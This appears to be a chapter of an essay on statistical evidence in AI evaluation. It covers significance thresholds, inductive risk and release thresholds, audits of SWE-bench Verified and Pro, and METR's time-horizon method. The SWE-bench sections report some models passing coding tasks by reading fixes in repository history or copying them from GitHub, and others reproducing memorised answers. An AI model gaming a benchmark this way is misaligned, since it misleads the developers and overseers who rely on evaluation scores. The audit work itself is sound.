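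McShane and colleagues also object that the usual starting assumption, an effect of exactly zero with no systematic error, is almost never true. Likewise, two different AI models are very unlikely to have exactly the same ability, so with enough tasks almost any lead becomes statistically significant. A buyer would learn more from the size of the lead than from its statistical significance.

Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, defend thresholds. They argue that a claim has not been tested if no outcome would count against it, and that dropping thresholds makes it easier to search data for a flattering result. In 2019 an editorial in a journal of the American Statistical Association urged researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant". But a task force that the association appointed later that year concluded that significance tests, properly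 applied, are important tools that researchers should keep. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) is a recent sign that the debate continues.

McShane and colleagues have the better case when someone only has to report a result, because a score difference with a confidence interval gives readers more information than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". But a company must either release a model or hold it back, and whatever evidence it treats as sufficient is a threshold, even if nobody has written it down. For such decisions, Mayo and Hand are right that it is better to state the threshold in advance.

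### Leaderboards and small tests

AI researchers often call a model "state of the art" because it has the best average score. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, checked how much lies behind such claims on ten public leaderboards. Oh compared the leading models in pairs, up to twenty models per leaderboard, and applied three tests to the one with the better average:

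- Its average lead should be more than a fifth of the standard deviation of its leads across datasets.
- It should win on more than 60% of the datasets.
- Reversing the ranking should require the removal of more than a fifth of the datasets.

Suppose model A beats model B by ten points on one dataset and loses by one point on each of four others. A's average is better by 1.2 points, which narrowly passes the test of size. But A wins on only 20% of the datasets, and the ranking reverses if someone removes the first dataset.

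At least one test failed in 39% of the pairs on HELM MMLU, which tests language models in 57 subjects, and in 75% of the pairs on a leaderboard for time-series forecasting. On HELM MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, which are the ones most often claimed to be the best, and using more subjects hardly helped. Scoring the same forecasting models on the same datasets by absolute instead of squared errors lowered the figure from 75% to 62%, because squaring gives one unusual dataset more influence over the average.

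Oh's cut-offs are also conventions. Oh does not claim that they are uniquely correct, and cites earlier work that recommended a win rate of 75%. On HELM MMLU, the share of pairs with a failure stayed above 30% whichever single cut-off Oh varied, so the finding does not depend on any one of them. A failure does not necessarily mean that the evidence is weak, because a buyer who will use a model for the same mixture of tasks as the benchmark may reasonably care only about the average. Oh accepts this, and asks authors to write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown. Like the label "suggestive", this wording keeps the result but weakens the claim.

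Two of the ten leaderboards have only eight datasets each. Oh also ran the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two models by size and checks whether they favour one model. Eight differences can have 256 patterns of pluses and minuses, so even a model that wins on all eight datasets gets an exact two-sided p-value of 2/256, or 0.0078. Fewer than one in ten pairs on these leaderboards reached 0.05. No pair could reach the stricter threshold of 0.005, so adopting it would rule out every claim of superiority there, however good the model.

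The usual 95% interval is also unreliable on small tests, because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve. If a model solves all 20 tasks in a test, Miller's formula for pass-or-fail tasks gives a standard error of zero, as though the model were certain to solve every future task. Yet a model that can solve 95% of such tasks will get a perfect score 36% of the time. If that model took many 20-task tests, the 95% interval would contain its true rate only 64% of the time. The Wilson interval, which is almost as easy to calculate, would contain it 92% of the time, and an exact binomial interval 98%. In a 2025 position paper, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova advised against the bell-curve method for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred items, because its error bars are too narrow.

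The same problem affects comparisons. If one model solves 20 of 20 tasks and another solves 16 of 20, the bell-curve formula gives a p-value of 0.025, while Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, gives 0.11. At a threshold of 0.05, the difference is therefore significant by the first method but not by the second. Whether an interval contains the true value as often as it should is a factual question, and anyone can check it by simulation without deciding which error is worse.

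### How bad a mistake would be

Philosophers have argued about whether scientists can avoid deciding which error is worse. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
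4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's work.

This is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People rightly demand more evidence for the claim about the drug. He also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had been that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

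Many philosophers had accepted that values influence which questions scientists ask, but not how they judge the answers. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, traces this division to the 1930s and 1940s, when philosophers hoped to keep science above the brutal cultural differences of the time. Rudner argued that values also enter into how scientists judge the answers.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses must make value judgements, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. This approach is attractive for AI testing. Suppose an institute estimates a 2% probability that a model could give serious help to someone building a weapon. One company plans to run the model behind filters, and another plans to publish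 it for anyone to download. A mistake would do far more harm in the second case, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits both companies, but both can use the 2% figure.

Rudner anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and so has still made a value judgement. This is not very convincing, because people can be 90% confident of rain without first accepting a further claim about their own confidence.

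Later defenders found better arguments. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's version, but reaches the same conclusion from the form in which scientists have to report to policymakers. If a reporting template offers only "low", "medium" and "high", an adviser whose estimate falls near a boundary must choose a side, and has reason to consider which mistake would do more harm. Heather Douglas had argued in 2000 that scientists face such choices even earlier, when they select methods and classify borderline observations. A grader who has to decide whether a half-correct answer counts as help with a weapon faces the same problem. Strict grading produces more misses and lenient grading more false alarms, so the reported probability already reflects the grader's choice.

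Jeffrey's advice is still useful. An institute that publishes its counts, grading rules and borderline answers lets readers apply their own thresholds and even regrade the answers. The estimates would still depend on value judgements, but readers could find and challenge those judgements more easily.

### A threshold worked out from costs

Once someone has a probability of danger and a cost for each error, simple algebra gives the threshold. Let q be the probability that a system is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm (withholding a harmless system) and M the cost of a miss (releasing a dangerous one). Withholding has an expected cost of (1 − q)F, and releasing has an expected cost of qM. Withholding is the cheaper choice when

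qM > (1 − q)F, which is the same as q > F/(F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

This threshold applies to the probability of danger, not to a p-value, but the same costs can also set an alpha. Suppose that one model in eleven is dangerous, and that danger raises a test result by 2.8 standard errors on average, an effect that an ordinary test at 0.05 detects 80% of the time. If a false alarm and a miss cost the same, the alpha with the lowest expected cost is about 1.3%, and the test misses 28% of dangerous models. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best alpha is about 28%, and the test misses 1.3%. Neither 0.05 nor 0.005 is close to the best alpha in both cases.

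The formula allows for only two options, but many companies can also release the model with extra safeguards, as several did in 2025 when tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. Set F at 1 and M at 99, and suppose the safeguards cost 0.2 and prevent 90% of the harm. The best choice is then to release without safeguards below a probability of about 0.2%, release with safeguards between about 0.2% and 7%, and withhold the model above about 7%. With this third option, the company should start taking precautions at a lower probability than the two-option formula gives, but should withhold the model only at a higher one.

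The costs are hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The first danger belongs in F and the second in M. The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. If a developer would lose nine times as much from a dangerous release as from a needless delay, but everyone together would lose 99 times as much, the threshold is 10% based on the developer's losses and 1% based on the public's. Better measurement could correct either estimate, but it could not establish that a developer ought to count other people's losses.

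### When the claim is that a model cannot do something

Most significance tests start from the assumption that there is no effect. If the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that assumption is the claim itself, and a short or careless test will nearly always fail to reject it. Such a test does not meet Mayo and Hand's minimal requirement that a result counts as evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have found flaws in the claim had there been any.

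Suppose a model fails in all 20 attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is r, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − r)^20. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. So with 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. For longer tests with no successes, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of attempts.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 1% |
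|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |

The remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. The tester starts from the assumption that the success rate is at least, say, 1%, and calls the model safe only if the results reject that assumption. This takes 299 failures in a row. A single success raises the requirement to 473 attempts. Alpha then becomes the accepted rate of false reassurance. Mayo and Hand mention a similar choice in a trial of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine, which started from the assumption that the vaccine's efficacy was at most 30%, rather than zero.

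These figures hold only if the attempts are independent and resemble the use that people are worried about. Twenty attempts with one clumsy prompt are weak evidence of what an expert could get from the same model. Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because someone who can try 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Setting an acceptable rate requires a judgment about how much harm from a success is tolerable, as well as facts about how often people can try.

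### Which reasons are evidence and which are values

Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would succeed in 10% of attempts while a harmless one would never succeed. After 20 failures, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of danger to 1.3%. If the company releases a model only when that probability is below 1%, it would still have to withhold this one. If a dangerous model would succeed in only 3% of attempts, the same 20 failures would lower the probability only to 5.7%.

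Evidence can challenge nearly every number behind this result. Records of earlier models can help check the 10%, and stronger attempts to draw out the ability can help check the assumed success rate. Simulations can show whether an interval is too narrow, and replications can show how many significant findings are false. Evidence can also challenge part of the cost estimate, including how many people a dangerous release would harm and how long a delay would last. When someone corrects one of these figures, a threshold that relies on it should change, for the same kind of reason that a capability claim should.

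How much weight to give those harms and delays is a value judgement. The case for a shared default is partly factual, since evidence can show whether a common threshold makes studies easier to compare, but people must still judge how much poor fit to accept for that convenience. Even if they agreed on every base rate, error rate and predicted harm, that agreement would not settle which threshold to choose. Alpha therefore counts against the strong form of the same-grounds thesis, even though plenty of evidence bears on it.

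The company in the example could reach a decision to release in two ways. Three more failed attempts would bring the probability of danger just under 1%. Raising the threshold to 2% would allow the release at once, but the company would have to justify it with a different estimate of the consequences of error, or a different view of how much they matter.

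## When a failed benchmark task counts against the test

A company that lowers its estimate of a model's danger after 20 failed attempts is assuming that the model caused the failures. If the test would also have rejected a successful attempt, the failures are evidence about the test rather than the model.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem early in the twentieth century. To predict the result of an experiment, a physicist needs the hypothesis under test and many others, including the theories behind the instruments. Duhem wrote in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that if the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which one. For example, Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many thought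 this refuted Newton's theory, but Duhem pointed out that a defender could keep the projectiles and change the assumptions about how water acts on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this problem holist underdetermination.

When a model attempts a coding task, the prediction that it will pass also depends on several assumptions:

1. The model can fix the bug.
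2. The description contains everything the model needs to know.
3. The hidden tests accept every correct fix.
4. The software environment and the grading program work.

If the model fails, at least one of these is probably false. A leaderboard always blames the first.

Some philosophers concluded from Duhem's point that evidence can never settle where the blame belongs. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replied that they were confusing what is logically possible with what is reasonable. Duhem would have agreed, since he thought that "good sense" eventually shows which assumption to give up, even though logic does not require it. But he warned that passions and interests disturb good sense, and that vanity makes physicists too indulgent towards their own theories and too severe towards other people's. A developer whose model has just failed a test faces a similar temptation to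 excuse the model and blame the test.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer an illness from its symptoms, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart. The auditor of a coding benchmark is more like the watchmaker, because they can read the hidden tests, run the original fix in the same environment, or correct a test and grade the same code again.

### Strict tests in SWE-bench Verified

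The original SWE-bench of 2023 had 2,294 tasks. OpenAI found that it could underestimate models' abilities, because some tests rejected correct fixes, some task descriptions were too vague, and some tests failed when run on the wrong operating system or version of Python. This was also a safety problem, because OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes autonomous software engineering as a key component of the "medium" risk level for model autonomy. An unfair test could therefore make a model look safer than it was. The expert review that produced the 500 Verified tasks was supposed to remove these faults.

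In 2025 Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, were confident that only 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were faulty. They relied on that review and on the projects' maintainers having accepted each original fix. The maintainers' approval shows that the original fix works, but the tests could still reject a different correct fix.

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4%. In 49 tasks the tests required details of one particular solution, in 26 they checked for features the description did not mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems.

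The task pylint-4551, for example, has overly strict tests. According to the issue report, a diagram tool should read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developers wrote for their fix, but the report never mentions that name. If a model solves the problem with a function that has a different name, the tests stop with an import error before they check what the model's code does.

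In sympy-18199, the hidden tests check for fixes that the task description doesn't request. The description covers one bug, in which a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic sometimes misses the root zero. The developers' original change also fixed two other problems with that function, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the bug described but failed on the other two.

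In both cases, anyone who compares the description with the tests can see that the task is at fault. If no model could legitimately pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so slow progress near the top may have been due more to a shortage of solvable tasks than to the models.

The ceiling is only approximate. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model might choose the name `get_annotation` by chance. The audit also left out the other 362 tasks. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to compare each of the 500 tasks' descriptions with its tests, and flagged 117 tasks (23%) whose tests were too strict. They then loosened those tests and regraded 2,186 failed fixes from the top 30 systems on the public leaderboard. Of these,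 61% passed, which would raise the systems' scores by up to 12 points.

Some of those fixes may be wrong, because a looser test can also let bad code through. When Aggarwal and Hu applied the same procedure to tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the fixes that had failed now passed. The 12 points are therefore best read as an upper limit, though the gap between 61% and 29% suggests that the original tests rejected many correct fixes.

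### Evidence of contamination

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A hidden requirement that stops most honest attempts may not stop a model that has memorized the answer, so contamination gives a larger advantage on faulty tasks. Suppose a model passes 400 tasks, of which 31 are faulty. It has solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%. If all 400 had been sound, it would have solved 96% of the sound tasks.

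OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. Given only the identifier of one task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task's description and the exact fix. This proves that the model had been trained on the answer, but it doesn't show how much such memorization raises a score.

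Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring that. They disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and rearranging or rewriting code without changing what it did. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. To check whether the disguise made tasks harder, they applied it to newer tasks, written after the models' release, and the models solved about as many as they had without it. This is good evidence that the models relied on familiar details, but they may have known Django in general rather than these tasks. A firm that builds websites with Django would want that knowledge, so it may be wrong to treat the whole drop as inflation of the original scores.

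### How models scored 80% on a test with 30% of its tasks broken

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages and adds written requirements to each issue report. OpenAI's contamination checks had found fewer and milder leaks in Pro. It did not report a comparable audit of Pro's tests, even though faulty tests were one of its two reasons for giving up Verified.

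OpenAI published that audit in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task whose description specified one space but whose hidden test required two.

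If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would have been 72.6% by the agents' count of broken tasks and 65.9% by the engineers'. But the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the leading model had passed 587 tasks, of which at least 56 were broken by the agents' count and at least 105 by the engineers'.

Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests checked too little. The agents found 30 tasks where this was the main fault, and the engineers found 69. Even a model that passed all of those would still need to pass another 26 or 36 tasks with other faults.

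Models could get some of these by guessing well, since they often follow the same conventions as a project's maintainers. The top 30 systems solved an average of 31% of the Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict. On Pro, solving 15% to 20% of the remaining broken tasks would be enough, but only for a model that also passed every sound task.

Other passes came from copying. Each Pro task came with the project's full history, which included the later change that fixed the problem. Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, audited Pro in May 2026 and found that Claude models had passed some tasks by reading the answer in that history, VentureBeat reported. Because of this copying, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in June. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex then rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's index and overtook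 Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied published fixes from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those solutions held up. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark, more than the gap between 80.3% and either ceiling. The model that scored 80.3% may have copied less, but copying on this scale would be enough to explain its score.

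### What an audit of failures misses

OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Models tend to pass tests that are too lenient, so an audit of failures will seldom find such tests. It can also make scores less accurate. Suppose a model writes correct fixes for 350 of 500 tasks. The tests wrongly reject 35 of those and wrongly accept 50 of its 150 bad fixes, which gives it 365 passes, or 73%. An audit of only the failures will restore the 35 correct fixes and raise the score to 80%. The true figure is 70%, so the audit increases the error from three points to ten.

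*SWE-ABS* looked for the opposite error, wrong fixes that pass the tests. It created plausible but wrong fixes, checked whether the existing tests would catch them, and added stronger tests where they did not. In one Django task, the original tests tried only passwords stored as text, so they passed 25 fixes that would mishandle a password stored as a number. Across the top 30 systems, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 fixes that had passed, or about one in five. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

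These added tests can have faults too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the *SWE-ABS* team inspected its own work and found 53 tasks in which new tests were tied to details of the original fix. The team revised or removed them before the main evaluation. The number of rejected fixes still depends on which behaviour the stronger tests require. A reader could reasonably ask, for example, whether the Django issue required support for numeric passwords.

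| Audit | What it examined | Errors it could find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 Verified tasks that o3 often failed | Mainly tests that are too strict | 82 faulty tasks |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 Verified tasks and 2,186 failed fixes | Tests that are too strict | Top scores up to 12 points too low |
| *SWE-ABS* | All 500 Verified tasks and 11,041 passing fixes | Tests that are too lenient | Top scores 14.6 points too high on average |
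| OpenAI, July 2026 | All 731 Pro tasks by filter, 286 in depth | Both | 200 or 249 broken tasks |
| Dan and colleagues | All 731 Pro tasks | Both | 480 tasks repaired or removed |

The two groups of reviewers in OpenAI's July audit looked for lenient tests and differed most on how many there were. One group found them in 4.1% of the benchmark and the other in 9.4%. But both groups saw only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could not find lenient tests that the filter had missed.

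### Repairing the test

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 of Pro's tasks and discarded 89. Faults in the grading program or software environment accounted for 247 of these, and unstated requirements for 141. If a test checked for something reasonable that the instructions had left out, engineers added it to the instructions. If the test was wrong, they usually discarded the task, because weakening a test to fit its instructions would change what the benchmark measures. To check a repair, a second engineer who had not seen the original task wrote a fix from the new instructions alone, and the repair went ahead only if that fix passed.

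This work shows how far a benchmark auditor can get around Duhem's problem. The old grading program sometimes could not install the hidden tests over a file the model had also edited, and two models lost 44 runs this way. With a corrected grading program they lost none, and a fix that had previously failed passed without being changed. Since only the grading program had changed, the earlier failure could not have been the model's fault.

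Changes to the instructions are harder to interpret. The best system solved 638 of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark, or 99.4%. But stating a previously hidden requirement makes a task easier as well as fairer, and some models may have memorised the fixes during training. The high score therefore does not prove that flaws in the benchmark caused nearly all the earlier failures.

### Why a fixed test gets worse

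Goodhart's law, that optimising a measure weakens it, can apply to a test with faulty tasks even if nobody cheats. Suppose the 82 tasks are the only faulty ones in SWE-bench Verified. A model that has solved 250 sound tasks and no faulty ones has 168 sound and 82 faulty tasks left, so about two thirds of its possible gains would come from better repairs. Once it has solved 400 sound tasks, only 18 of them are left, and more than four fifths of its possible gains would come from faulty tasks.

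Developers test many changes to a model and keep those that raise its score. When scores are low, most of those changes will make the model better at fixing bugs. As scores approach the ceiling, many of them will make it better at recalling Django's history or guessing what its maintainers would have done. So even though the test hasn't changed, a point gained at 80% is weaker evidence of progress than a point gained at 50%.

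The results on the real benchmark fit this explanation. Aggarwal and Hu flagged as faulty only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the top systems solved, but 85% of the tasks that none of them solved.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) argues that maintainers should therefore keep correcting benchmarks after release, as programmers do with software. Its audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, led to repairs the maintainers released as version 2.1. Regular repairs slow the decline, but they also make a score hard to interpret without the version number.

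### Benchmarks for reasoning and safety

Coding is a relatively easy case because an auditor can run the code. Establishing that a test measures "reasoning" or "harmlessness" is much harder. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% came with a definition of what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers read the same article, their judgements were only moderately consistent, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

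Poor validity matters more in a safety benchmark than in a coding benchmark, because the results may lead a company to release a dangerous model rather than just mislead a buyer. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for known risks. They also found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which count a rude reply and instructions for a weapon as equal failures. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

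A pass rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Multiplying the share it did not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations gives, per 100,000 requests of all kinds, about one harmful answer on self-harm and about seven involving hate or toxicity. A difference of less than three percentage points in refusal rates therefore becomes a sixfold difference in estimated exposure. This estimate assumes that real requests resemble the test's and that every answer the model does not refuse is harmful.

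### The evidence behind the revisions

The case against the SWE-bench tests rested largely on the same kinds of evidence as the claims about the models. To decide whether a model can fix a bug, people run its code and check whether it does what the issue report requested. The auditors did the same with fixes that the benchmark had rejected or accepted, and found that it had often graded them incorrectly. The contamination findings, like capability claims, came from experiments on models. The same-grounds thesis therefore holds up well for answer keys and grading programs.

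But auditors also had to decide how much a competent programmer should infer from a vague request. Aggarwal and Hu note that a wrong fix that passes is enough to show that a test is weak, while a fix that fails may be wrong. To show that a test is too strict, someone has to judge the failed fix against an informal description. This helps explain why OpenAI's agents and engineers could examine the same 286 tasks and disagree about a net 49 of them. More evidence about the code would not settle all of those disagreements, because some are about how much guidance a fair task should give.

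The evidence also didn't determine what to do about the faults. OpenAI abandoned Pro and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. Dan and colleagues spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing it, although they knew that the best models would then solve nearly everything. The repaired benchmark still separates smaller and cheaper systems, which many people use, but it is not much help to a company measuring progress at the frontier.

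*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that validity depends on the claim drawn from a score as well as the test. Wider claims need more evidence, and a flawed test can still support a narrow one. A 40-point lead on SWE-bench Verified would probably survive any of these corrections. A lead of a few points might not, because the corrections change each system's score by a different amount. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered the leading system's score by 16.6 points and the runner-up's by 12.0, which reversed their order.

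## Choosing the tasks and the scoring model when measuring what AI can do

An auditor can show that a coding test is wrong by running the code it rejected. Many other choices behind a score are harder to check. Someone has to decide which tasks to include, how much each should count, and what formula will turn thousands of passes and failures into one number. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made these choices for its time horizon, a widely followed measure of AI progress. METR publishes the results of individual runs and has revised the measure several times, so outsiders can see which choices evidence could settle.

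A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

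Alexander Barry described the method in a March 2026 research note for METR. It has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. The suite it used for most of 2026 has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks.
2. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If there are no usable times, someone estimates the length.
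3. Each model attempts each task several times, usually eight, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve to each model's results, relating its success rate to the length of the task.

The curve is p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For a task of length h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of h and β that make the model's passes and failures most probable.

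The same two numbers, h and β, give the horizon for any other success rate. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, so β(log h − log t) = log 4. Solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. With the same h and a steeper slope of 1, it is 3 hours.

A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed, compared with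 about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

### Corrections and changes of target

The first big revision came in January 2026 with METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR removed 15 tasks, changed 53 and added 73, expanding the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It made most of the removals and changes because a task's description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat on it. Auditors had fixed SWE-bench for similar reasons.

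Unlike the repairs, the added tasks did not correct a mistake, but they also changed the results. Together with the repairs and some random variation between runs, they lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, progress looked faster, with the horizon's doubling time since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it attributed to not having "rigid selection criteria". It considered the new suite better overall and accepted that it was now estimating a slightly different quantity.

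METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. On the new tasks, the figures were 116 and 119 minutes, so the change of software accounts for little of the revision.

Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. However, the two suites share 155 tasks, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the tasks were all different. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns against treating the suites as independent replications.

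In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that could be recognised without deciding what the time horizon was for. Its software subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β when searching for the best h and β. This pulled every slope towards zero and made the curves too shallow. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so its horizon comes out too long. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

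By then the best models were passing most of the suite. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, since no task was longer than 30 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks, as well as open-ended ones that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is longer than any task in the old suite, so METR could not have established this result without new tasks.

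### A better record and a shorter horizon

The March note also shows that improving a model's results can lower its 50% horizon. METR's corrected curve gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When Barry changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the 50% horizon fell to about 9 hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours.

The cause is the slope of the curve. The real record, with its 12-hour horizon, fits a slope of 0.6, while the altered record implies a slope of about 0.95. On a one-minute task, the shallow curve gives a failure rate of about 1.9%, and the steep curve about 0.25%. Opus 4.6 did sometimes fail at very easy tasks, and each of those failures is more than seven times as probable under the shallow curve. Because the fitting procedure selects the curve that makes the whole record most probable, a few failures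 on easy tasks are enough to make the slope shallow.

The slope then affects the curve for long tasks. Both curves give a success rate of about 61% on tasks of five and a half hours, but the steep one falls to 50% at nine hours and the shallow one at 12. Results on long tasks should show which curve is right, but the suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Barry found a large effect only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the upper limit of the suite's task lengths.

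METR (2026) had already described a related problem in January. A two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom of a model's record separately, so a model that gets better at tasks it seldom solves may end up with a shorter 80% horizon. METR suggested that a more flexible curve would be better, but said it had kept the simple one partly so that people could understand it.

A measure of ability is faulty, whatever its use, if it can fall when a model does better. Many other curves would avoid this fault, but they don't all give the same horizon.

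### Choosing among defensible curves

Barry tried eleven alternative scoring methods. One assumes that every AI model has at least a 0.5% chance of failing any task, however easy. Another drops the formula and averages the success rate on tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, estimates of the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and estimates of the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The estimates for most other models varied less.

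Barry compared the curves by cross-validation, leaving out each family of tasks in turn, fitting each curve to the rest, and using it to predict the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. It implies a 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes. Several other curves did nearly as well, so the test narrowed the choice but did not settle it.

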